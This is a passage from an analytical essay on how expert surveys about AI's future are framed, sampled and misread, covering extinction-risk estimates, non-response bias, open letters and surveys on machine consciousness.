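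The theory fits the question about jobs well. The alternative to "machines can do every job" is "there is at least one job they cannot do", and the survey had just asked respondents to name a job that would be hard to automate. Many named work like their own. Computing and mathematics was the largest category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. The theory predicts that respondents with such a job fresh in mind will find full automation less likely and so give it a later date. Nobody has yet tested this by asking about all jobs before asking for a hard-to-automate one.

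### Three questions about extinction

Answers to the three versions of the extinction question come closer to agreeing. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the averages, and the paper by Grace and colleagues gives the number of replies and the share that were 10% or more.

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Replies | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
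|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Adding a deadline to the question lowered the mean and the share, as it should. But asking specifically about loss of control raised both, even though the narrower question should have received lower answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end humanity (people could also use it to design a plague).

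Most of the median's jump from 5% to 10% comes from respondents rounding their answers. On the broad question, 53% of respondents answered less than 10%, and at least half answered 5% or less, so only about 3% can have picked a number between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in that range, the median stays at 5% as long as slightly more than half of the group answers below 10%, and it jumps to 10% when a majority answers 10% or more. A change of four percentage points in the share answering below 10% was enough to cause the jump.

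Rounding can exaggerate a reversal like this one, but it cannot create one. If someone believes 7% for the whole and 6% for the part and rounds both the same way, the rounded numbers will be either equal or in the right order.

Chance might have produced this reversal, since groups of this size would differ by four points or more in the share about one time in eleven through random variation alone. The 3.2-point difference between the means is better evidence that the reversal is real. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is plausible when half of them are at 10% or below and a few run up to 100%, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, and chance would seldom produce a difference as large as 3.2. The medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey, as AI Impacts notes, although only 149 and 162 people answered those two versions. The reversal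 is therefore probably real, but it is a difference of about three points rather than a doubling.

No respondent saw more than one version, so none contradicted herself. But if everyone would have rated loss of control no higher than AI in general, the averages of the randomly assigned groups would have come out in that order too, apart from chance. A reversal that isn't due to chance means that some people would have given the narrow question a higher number than the broad one. The averages don't show who these people are, and many would presumably correct themselves if they saw both questions on one page.

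Support theory explains only part of this. It predicts that estimates for the separate causes of extinction will add up to more than the estimate for the total, but not that the estimate for a single cause will exceed it. That stronger error is called the conjunction fallacy, and it tends to occur when added detail makes a story easier to imagine. The phrase "human inability to control" AI suggests how extinction could happen, while "future AI advances" does not. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans did lose control, in which case a higher answer would be coherent.

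A larger discrepancy has had less attention. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad one. The extremely bad category should therefore get at least as much probability as extinction alone, but its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the broad extinction question. The two questions don't match exactly, because respondents to the five-outcome question had to assume that machines able to do every task would exist. But that assumption should increase the danger if it has any effect.

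This time support theory predicts the direction of the difference. Respondents who have to divide 100% among outcomes see four alternatives to disaster written out and give each a share, while those who type in only the chance of extinction have to think of the alternatives themselves. The extinction question also came at the end of the survey, after other questions about AI's future, and that may have raised people's answers. The medians for the two questions are both 5%, but the means are too far apart for chance to explain in a survey of this size, although Grace and colleagues describe the results as close.

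### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, rather than that two outcomes are equally likely. The psychologists Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin described this habit in 1999, after noticing that surveys collected more answers of exactly 50% than the number of answers just above and below 50% would suggest.

Such answers would hardly affect the median on extinction, but they would affect the mean. If four in every hundred respondents typed 50 to say they didn't know, they would account for two of the mean's 16 points. These answers would not always break the coherence rules. A person who answers 50% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years breaks none of them, although her answers, taken literally, imply that if the event does not happen in the first 10 years, it certainly won't happen in the following 40.

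The answers to one question in the 2023 survey give some reassurance that people weren't choosing the middle option just because they didn't know. The question asked how likely it was that an argument for runaway technological progress was broadly correct, and the median answer was "about even chance". If many people had chosen that option because they didn't know, it should have been clearly more popular than the options next to it, but 24% chose it, 24% chose "unlikely" and 20% chose "likely". However, these respondents were choosing from five ranges, and people may be more likely to answer "fifty-fifty" when they have to enter a number themselves.

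### Answers that only look inconsistent

Of the optimists, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers are consistent, because a person can expect a good outcome and still think disaster is possible. For example, she might give 65% to good outcomes, 20% to neutral ones, 10% to bad ones and 5% to extremely bad ones, which adds up to 100%.

In the same survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, and 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These views are also compatible, because the public can worry about the wrong dangers while real ones exist.

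Medians can also make coherent answers look incoherent. The medians for the five long-run outcomes were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%, although each person's answers had to add up to 100%. The means do add up to 100%. A wrong total for the medians therefore doesn't show that any respondent made an error. Comparing the median for a part with the median for the whole is a safer check, because if every respondent puts the part no higher than the whole, the part's median can't be higher either.

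### No belief, or a noisy one?

The most charitable explanation for inconsistent survey answers is that respondents have beliefs but report them inaccurately. One might type 5 when she means 7, another might misread a word, and the errors would mostly cancel out in the average. This could be roughly true of the three extinction questions, whose means are within five points of each other.

Random errors cannot explain the gap between the automation dates. They would affect both groups alike, and with hundreds of people in each, they could not put one median at 20 years and the other at 70. The difference must come from something in the questions. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable", rather than say that experts disagree. He considers this a rather philosophical point and recommends pooling the two questions, which by his preferred method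 gives a 50% chance of automation by 2073. Pooling stops readers from picking whichever date they like, but it combines two questions that respondents treated as different, so few of them may actually believe in 2073.

A researcher whose forecast is "undefined" may still know a good deal about how fast robots are improving and which parts of her own job are hard to automate, without ever having combined this knowledge into a date. A question about tasks would then bring some of it to mind, and a question about surgeons and salespeople would bring up the rest. The answers also followed events, which they should not have done if respondents were only guessing. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date for jobs moved 48 years earlier and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. Both groups had apparently noticed the same thing.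 Although the survey is poor evidence for any particular year, it is decent evidence that researchers came to expect automation sooner than they had a year before.

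## Who is asked, and who replies?

Survey answers can be coherent and hold up under every change of wording, and still come from an unrepresentative group. Before a survey records a researcher's opinion, she has to choose a career in AI, the organisers have to put her on their list, and she has to answer their email. The people who drop out at each step may think differently from those who remain.

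The sampling frame is the list from which survey organisers choose people to invite. Non-response bias is the error that occurs when people who reply hold different views from people who don't. Critics of AI surveys mostly argue about these two, but which people choose a career in the field may matter just as much.

### How beliefs steer careers

Imagine 10,000 computer science students who have all seen the same evidence about AI. A thousand of them conclude that it is very dangerous, and one in ten of these goes into AI safety research, as does one in 200 of the other 9,000. The field then has 145 members, 100 of whom think AI is very dangerous. A flawless survey of the field would find that 69% held this view, compared with 10% of the students, although nobody had learned anything new.

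Safety researchers may be worried because of what they learned after joining the field, or because people who were already worried were more likely to join. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, because both predict a worried field. Separating them would require asking people for their estimates before they chose a career and again some years later.

Beliefs probably sort the people who build AI in the opposite direction, because anyone who thinks a technology might kill everyone has a reason not to work on it, and a reason to leave if she comes to think so later. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026. A later poll of Anthropic's staff would therefore include one fewer worried person. But Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely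 believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. If many of them do believe this, many worried people have stayed.

Scientists who think consciousness is a tractable problem are more likely to study it than those who think the question is confused, so a poll of consciousness researchers will include few of the latter.

A job can also change what a person says. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. It is less clear whether such stakes lead people to overstate or understate the danger. An engineer with shares in an AI company loses money if governments restrict its products, so she has a motive to play the danger down. But investors may like hearing that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous, and a safety researcher's grants depend on funders taking the danger seriously. Coxon says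 that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible. He is only one source, and he had just quit in protest, but if he is right, anonymous surveys will show more worry than interviews do.

The UCL survey included one question in which employers have an obvious interest, whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of industry researchers said yes, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics were closer to the public. The five-point gap is small for a question so close to the companies' business, and part of it may come from who chooses to work in industry. AI Impacts checked industry and academia separately on extinction in 2023, and the median estimate was at least 5% in both.

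### Estimates from different groups

Groups differ in their estimates, as we would expect if people's beliefs influence which groups they join. The highest median below comes from a poll of attendees at a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. The 2022 figures come from the persuasion tournament.

| Group | Year | Replies | What they estimated | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
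| AI safety and existential-risk leaders | 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause specified | 2100 | 25% |
| Authors at AI conferences and journals | 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% |
| Authors at AI conferences and journals | 2023 | 655 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 5% |
| General existential-risk experts | 2022 | 15 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 4.75% |
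| AI experts | 2022 | 59, including the next row | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | See above | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 88 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The top figure is about 66 times the bottom one, but the two groups answered different questions. The summit's attendees counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. They also answered more than three years after the tournament, and AI improved enormously in that time. The 59 are only those who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

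The tournament's own groups make a fairer comparison. They all answered the same question in the same year, so differences in wording cannot explain the gaps between their answers. The general existential-risk experts' median was about 12 times the superforecasters', and the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. There were few AI experts, however, and Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median, which overlaps slightly with the superforecasters' 0.10% to 0.75%. The experts may have known something that the superforecasters didn't, or they may have become experts because they were already worried.

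The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a similar pattern a decade earlier. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they sent the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Among other things, they asked how likely human-level AI was to be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, with existential catastrophe as the example.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
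|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |

People who had travelled to a conference about human-level machines were three times as pessimistic as the most-cited researchers in the field, and more than twice as likely to reply. People more interested in the subject were apparently both more worried and more willing to fill in a questionnaire, which produces non-response bias. The overall average is 17% if each group is weighted by its number of replies, but 12% if weighted by the number of people invited.

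### Who gets an invitation

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The selection rule is clear and anyone can repeat it, but it gives a student who helped with one experiment the same chance of an invitation as the professor who ran the project. It also leaves out everyone who didn't publish at those venues that year.

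The choice of venues seems to have made little difference to the answers. The 2022 survey covered only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Authors from these two made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted a broader group and had no ready-made list, so they started with 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related sections of arXiv, an online archive of preprints. They emailed 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors, chosen at random. The full list included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. About a quarter of those who replied said their job did not mostly involve AI.

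Either group could reasonably count as "AI researchers", so a difference between the two surveys doesn't necessarily mean that one of them went wrong. A newspaper that writes "AI researchers believe" should still say which group it means. Where respondents work matters too. The UCL questionnaire was available only in English. Of the respondents who named a country, 11% worked in the UK and 8% in China, which seems low for a country that does so much AI research.

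Both frames also depend on publication. AI companies keep much of their best work secret, so some of the people who know most about the strongest models may not have published anything recently. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that AI research was rapidly becoming private when they ran their survey in 2024. As that continues, a frame based on papers will miss more of these people.

### What counts as a reply

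In the UCL survey, 7,595 people started the questionnaire, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of the responses. The response rate is 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3%, depending on which group is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace puts the UCL rate at 4% and compares it with 15% for her own survey, but her 15% includes people who answered only some of the questions.

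| | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | UCL survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 (15.0%) | Not reported |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | Varies by question | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The AI Impacts response rate is nearly four times the UCL rate (15% versus 4%), but only 2.7 times if we count only people who finished. The denominators also differ. Grace and colleagues removed 1,607 addresses that did not work, and their rate would be 13.8% if they had kept them.

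Money probably explains much of the remaining difference. Before the main mailing in 2023, the AI Impacts team offered $50 to one random group of researchers and nothing to another. The group offered money replied so much more often that the team then extended the offer to everyone. The team also announced the survey beforehand and sent several reminders, while O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and sent two.

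Neither rate is unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. Another survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, had a rate of 8%. But these comparisons only show that other surveys have the same problem. Bias depends on why people didn't reply. A survey with a 5% response rate can have no bias if the other 95% were simply busy, while one with a 60% rate can have a large bias if the other 40% deleted the email because they thought the questions were absurd.

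### How much the silent majority could change

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who got the broadest extinction question gave a probability of 10% or more. About 15 of every 100 invited researchers replied, so 47% would mean about seven such answers per 100 invited. Without any assumption about the other 85, the true share could be anywhere from 7%, if all of them would have given lower answers, to 92%, if all of them would have answered 10% or more. The same calculation for the UCL survey, where 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry, gives a range from 0.1% to 96%.

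The ends of these ranges are not believable. If 7% of the researchers on the list were worried, every one of them must have replied. If 10% were worried, about 70% of them must have replied, compared with 9% of the others. If 20% were worried, the figures would be 35% and 10%, which is still a very large difference for an email that didn't mention risk.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how to describe the cases in between in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). Let f be the fraction of people on the list who reply, and let ρ be the correlation, across everyone on the list, between holding an opinion and replying. If σ is the standard deviation of opinions, then selective replying shifts the average by

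error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

A truly random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ / √n. Setting the two equal gives the size of the random sample that would be just as inaccurate:

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

With 2,778 replies from 20,066 addresses, f is 0.138 and f / (1 − f) is 0.16. If ρ is just 0.05, a correlation too small to see on a graph, then 1 / ρ² is 400 and the 2,778 replies are about as informative as 65 random ones. Emailing ten times as many people and getting ten times as many replies would not help, because f and ρ would stay the same, and so would the effective sample size.

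Even 65 random replies are enough for a rough answer. A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to an error of about six percentage points, so the true share would be 41% instead of the survey's 47%. That correlation would arise if about 17% of the researchers who would answer 10% or more had replied, compared with 13.5% of the rest. The ordinary margin of error for a sample of 1,321 is about 2.7 points, less than half the size of this error, so the margins that surveys report can be much too narrow. Still, a six-point error would not change the conclusion that a large minority of these researchers see a risk of 10% or more.

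The 5% median is more sensitive to who replies. Of those who replied, 58% gave extremely bad long-run outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If people with this view were 38% more likely to reply than everyone else (17.4% against 12.6%), only half of all those asked would hold it, and any larger difference would put the median for the whole group below 5%. It might not fall far, because many of the answers below 5% could be 2% or 3%.

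Meng's formula can also make a low response rate look worse than it is, because there is no reason to expect ρ to be the same in both surveys. With ρ at 0.05, the UCL survey's 4,260 replies would be only as accurate as a random sample of 18. The bias depends on the ratio between the two sides' response rates. If worried researchers are 1.26 times as likely to reply as the rest, a true share of 41% becomes 47% whether 4% of the list replies or 15%. A higher response rate reduces the bias only if the more reluctant side's response rate rises by a larger proportion than the other's.

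### Evidence that the bias is small

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that worried researchers had little opportunity to select themselves into the survey. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who opened the survey could see only three pages without answering anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of them left at that stage. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw what the survey was about.

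The high completion rate in 2023 is good evidence that dropouts made little difference to that year's results. The evidence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey, but the medians on extinction were the same in both years, which suggests that the same was true in 2022.

Recognising the organisers may also have affected who replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticises the 2023 survey, discusses effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Researchers who knew of a link between AI Impacts and that movement might have been more or less likely to reply. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found no systematic difference in response rates, though she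 says this was not a careful experiment. Even equal response rates would not rule out bias, because a logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics without changing the total. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be a better test.

Her strongest evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. People rarely spend 15 minutes on a survey for the sake of a cause they have barely thought about, so committed campaigners are very unlikely to have produced the 5% median.

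Removing the most committed respondents does not correct for people who refused to take part, however. Suppose that many researchers find talk of the distant future of AI silly and delete any email about it. They would be missing from both the whole sample and the group that had thought little about the subject, so both medians would be too high. In 2024 the team asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected the survey to have, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace suggests that refusals of this kind might account for something like 10% of non-respondents. If all of those people would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 47% would fall to 43%.

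The team also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied. Women were only 66% as likely to reply as the average person on the list and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the list, so even if their mean estimate was ten points lower than men's, the overall mean would be off by only a third of a point. Researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as average and gave higher medians for extinction, so including more of them would have raised the result. Survey organisers can correct for demographic differences like these by giving more weight to the groups that replied less, but they can't correct for differences in opinion this way because they don't know what the people who didn't reply think.

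In 2019 a team led by Baobao Zhang surveyed authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. The survey asked about the same five long-run outcomes, and 524 of 2,652 people replied. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in all three AI Impacts surveys. The invitations, the earlier questions and the mix of people who replied could each have contributed to the difference. Opinion could also have dipped in 2019 and recovered, but a return to the same median would be a coincidence. Because answers clustered at round numbers, a fairly small change in who replied could have moved the median from 5% to 2%.

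The direct way to learn about non-respondents is to press some of them for answers. Müller and Bostrom tried this after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told them that he wouldn't think of answering such a biased questionnaire. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. Those replies gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did, but Müller and Bostrom accepted that three replies were too few to settle the question.

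A better-funded attempt could learn more from 200 non-respondents than from several thousand people who reply readily. Suppose AI Impacts picked 200 non-respondents at random and offered them enough money that 160 answered. Grace mentions that her team could do this on some scale. If 48 of the 160 gave 10% or more, the share giving 10% or more among all 200 would be between 24% and 44%, whatever the other 40 think. For the whole list, the possible range would shrink from 7–92% to about 27–44%, apart from chance error in picking the 200.

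### Signatures without a denominator

Open letters are an extreme case of non-response, because they record only the people who agree. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of several leading AI companies, but nobody knows how many others saw it and decided not to sign.

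Three years later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). If 10,000 employees could have signed, this would be 12% of them, and if 50,000 could have, it would be 2%. Neither percentage would measure support, because someone who didn't sign may disagree, may have missed the email, or may agree in private but not want her name on a public list.

Social pressure could also increase the number of signatures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2026 statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An employee whose boss has signed risks less by signing, and may feel she ought to.

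Readers can also easily infer too much from the signatures. The 2026 statement warns of a "real risk" that AI could develop faster than people can understand or control it, and asks the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It gives no probability of extinction and does not call for an immediate slowdown. People who put the danger at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. One signatory's comment describes the world as locked in a deadly race, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

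Letters do establish a minimum, in this case 1,171 people in the industry who were willing to sign that request. Readers can check who many of them are, which they can't do with an anonymous survey. This is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI, but it can't show what most employees think.

A survey can show what experts in a field think, if enough of the right people reply, because it records disagreement as well as support. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed. A letter calling for a slowdown could have collected hundreds of signatures from the first group without showing that slightly more people favoured speeding up.

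Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Comparing this figure with the earlier 35% can't establish that support for slowing down rose over those three years, although a rise would not be surprising given the advances in that time.

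The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. The most restrictive option was "much slower", so respondents could not choose a stop. A question about frontier AI concerns a handful of companies, and a researcher could want those companies to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medical imaging. Differences in who was sampled could matter as much. A poll of people who attend AI safety workshops might have found a majority for slowing down even in 2023. To measure the change in opinion, someone would have to ask the same kind of authors the 2023 question again and get a similar proportion of them to reply.

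AI Impacts may already have some of the data, because it ran its survey again in 2024 with almost the same questions. In October 2025 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon".

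## What do surveys on consciousness show?

Surveys on machine consciousness cover three questions: whether a machine could ever be conscious, whether one already is, and whether one will be by a certain year. An expert can answer "yes" to the first, "no" to the second and "probably not" to the third without contradiction. The experts behind a headline such as "Experts think AI could be conscious" may therefore hold almost any view on whether the AI people use today is conscious.

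### Possible, present or predicted

Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues (2022) put 22 questions to people at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and published the answers of 166 researchers in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations*. When asked whether machines such as robots could have consciousness, now or in the future, about two-thirds said yes or probably yes. The question covers any machine anyone might ever build, so even a researcher who expects the first conscious robot in the year 3000 should say yes.

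The 2020 PhilPapers survey, a poll of academic philosophers with 1,785 respondents, asked which groups have some conscious members. Of those who answered, 39% accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 3% said the same of current ones. Only 95% included adult humans. Few philosophers seriously doubt that adult humans are conscious, so some of the other 5% probably misread the question or were protesting against it. Similar answers could also account for part of the 3% for current AI systems.

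Other surveys ask for probabilities. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Noemi Dreksler and her colleagues randomly selected 10,550 names from the list of authors that AI Impacts had compiled for its 2023 survey. Their emails reached 9,407 people in May 2024, and 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question. The invitation offered $50 and said only that the survey was about AI, so an interest in consciousness can't have attracted many of them. The team also recruited 838 US adults through an online panel, matched to the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and kept 825 of them after an attention check. Half of each group estimated the chance that an AI system with subjective experience exists in 2024, 2034 and 2100. The other half named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

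Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed specialists. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports forecasts from 67 people, whom they chose for having thought deeply about the subject and not as a representative sample. Their questionnaire, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025), counted both AI systems and simulated brains as digital minds. They asked recipients not to forward it but to suggest other suitable people. That keeps out cranks, but it also means the group grew through the organisers' own contacts, and few people who think the whole topic is confused can have been on the list.

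| Respondents | Question | Answer | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness researchers, 2018–19 | Could machines be conscious, now or in the future? | About 67% | Share saying yes or probably |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Are some future AI systems conscious? | 39% | Share accepting or leaning towards it |
| Philosophers, 2020 | Are some current AI systems conscious? | 3% | Share accepting or leaning towards it |
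| AI researchers, 2024 | Does a conscious AI system exist today? | 1% | Median probability |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Will one exist in 2034? | 25% | Median probability |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Will one exist in 2100? | 70% | Median probability |
| Digital-minds specialists, 2025 | Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% | Median probability |
| Digital-minds specialists, 2025 | Will one exist by 2030? | 20% | Median probability |
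| Digital-minds specialists, 2025 | Will one exist by 2100? | 65% | Median probability |

The US public's median estimates were 5% for 2024, 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. All three groups therefore gave between 60% and 70% for the end of the century, although they know very different things about AI and about minds. Dreksler's team found no significant difference between the forecasts of AI researchers and the public, so knowing how to build a language model apparently does little to change a person's view of whether one will ever have feelings.

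Some answers are easy to misquote because the specialists had to assume, in parts of the questionnaire, that the first digital mind would exist by 2040. Their answers in those parts describe what would happen in that case, not whether they expect it.

### A quarter of researchers, or a 25% chance?

The table's last column matters because people confuse the two kinds of number. In the manuscript of his book *AI and Consciousness: A Skeptical Overview*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) cites the survey by Dreksler's team as finding that 25% of the AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. His October 2025 draft also gives 25% for the ten-year figure, but 60% for 2100.

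The survey's 25% is a median probability. The 265 researchers given the date format entered the probability that a conscious AI system would exist in 2034, and half of them entered 25% or less. The mean was 34%. The median doesn't measure how many researchers expect conscious AI by then. If all of them had entered 25%, the median would be 25% even though none of them expected it. If a quarter had been certain of it and the rest had entered 0%, the median would be 0%.

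The paper contains enough data to estimate the share. Of the 265 respondents who gave probabilities, a quarter answered 60% or more and half answered 25% or less, so between a quarter and a half thought that conscious AI was more likely than not by 2034. Of the 244 who named years instead, about a quarter gave 2034 or earlier as the year by which conscious AI would be 50% likely. By these measures, Schwitzgebel's 25% is close to the lowest the true share could be, though only by accident.

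An earlier question in the same survey gave a much higher share. It asked 570 of the AI researchers for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have subjective experience, and 59% chose 2024 or 2034. But the only other choices were "2100 or later" and "never", so some researchers who had a year like 2050 in mind may have picked 2034 because it was the closest option.

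Schwitzgebel argues more broadly that near-term AI consciousness is neither obviously impossible nor obviously on its way. The correction doesn't undermine this argument, because it rests mainly on the published views of leading theorists. But the range from 25% to 59% is a better guide to how the field divides than any single number.

AI researchers misjudged what their colleagues think. Their median guess of how the typical AI expert would answer for 2034 was 50%, twice the real figure.

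In other ways the answers are more consistent than the forecasts about automation. Asking for dates rather than percentages made no significant difference to the combined forecasts, whereas in the 2023 AI Impacts survey it moved the date for machines doing every task by 17 years. The researchers who gave percentages put the average chance of conscious AI by 2100 at 61% and the chance that it will never exist at about 27%. These figures are compatible, since they leave about 12% for the years after 2100, although the team had already removed anyone whose probabilities fell over time. A group's answers can also be consistent even when its members have different things in mind.

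### What people mean by the word

Before it defined anything, the survey showed 197 of the AI researchers a list of eight capacities and asked which ones consciousness requires.

| Capacity | AI researchers who called it necessary for consciousness |
|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 79% |
| Perception and awareness | 65% |
| Subjective experience | 53% |
| Intelligence | 52% |
| Free will | 49% |
| Emotions | 36% |
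| Pleasure or pain | 32% |

Most philosophers who write about consciousness mean subjective experience by it, so 53% is low. Dreksler's team suggests that respondents may have used the word differently, misunderstood the short descriptions or not read them closely. The result is a problem for any survey that asks about "conscious" machines without explaining the term, as the one at the consciousness meetings appears to have done. Someone who thinks consciousness is mostly self-awareness and intelligence will expect it to arrive as AI improves, while someone who means experiences like the felt sting of a pinch may see no connection between those and AI progress.

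Most of the survey therefore used the phrase "subjective experience", with a definition that mentioned pleasure and pain and appeared when a respondent moved the cursor over the phrase. Even so, when the team asked 254 AI researchers about systems that can suffer, their average estimate for 2100 was 41%, compared with 61% for subjective experience. Part of that gap makes sense, because a machine might see colours without ever being in pain. But the word "suffering" may also have led respondents to picture something more like an animal, and to be more doubtful. If so, some respondents hadn't pictured pain when they answered the general question, despite the definition.

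Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is to define consciousness. The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik said in MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) that consciousness is hard to study because it is hard to define. Schwitzgebel thinks that examples, such as the taste of coffee, define it well enough and that the difficulty lies in measuring it. He may be right about scientists who share the examples, but a survey has to explain them in two sentences to people hurrying through a form.

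Surveys about animals have the same difficulty. In 2024 Matthew Zipple and colleagues published a survey of 100 researchers who study animal behaviour, in which 78% said that most or all birds have emotions and 53% said that most or all fish do. In the PhilPapers survey, 65% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some fish are conscious. We can't infer from these results that philosophers are more willing than biologists to attribute mental states to fish, because the questions differed. An animal might be conscious without having emotions, and "some fish" is a weaker claim than "most or all fish".

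### Half an expert each

Judging whether a machine is conscious requires knowing what features consciousness depends on and whether the machine has those features. AI researchers know about the machines, but most have no training in theories of consciousness, and their median confidence in their own forecasts was 51%. Consciousness scientists know the theories, but few of them build AI systems, and those surveyed in 2018 and 2019 answered before ChatGPT was released.

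AI researchers seem to accept that they need help from other fields. Asked whose expertise matters for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, they gave technical AI experts an average of 3.05 on a scale from 0 to 4, and neuroscientists and psychologists 3.00. Philosophers of mind averaged 2.56, and the AI system's own statements averaged 1.89. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that people would be able to tell that a conscious AI system was conscious was 60%. By their own account, the question they had just answered might never be settled, even if the answer is yes.

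Surveys of consciousness scientists have a further weakness because no theory is dominant and each has its own following. When researchers rate theories at a conference, the ratings partly reflect who attends. A laboratory that sends ten students will raise its favourite theory's ratings more than one that sends two. Organisers also decide which theories are presented. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) compare the five theories whose defenders took part in a 2022 debate, and warn that these don't represent the field. All five rely mainly on the brain's cortex, while some other theories place consciousness in older structures beneath it.

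### Most promising theory, or pseudoscience?

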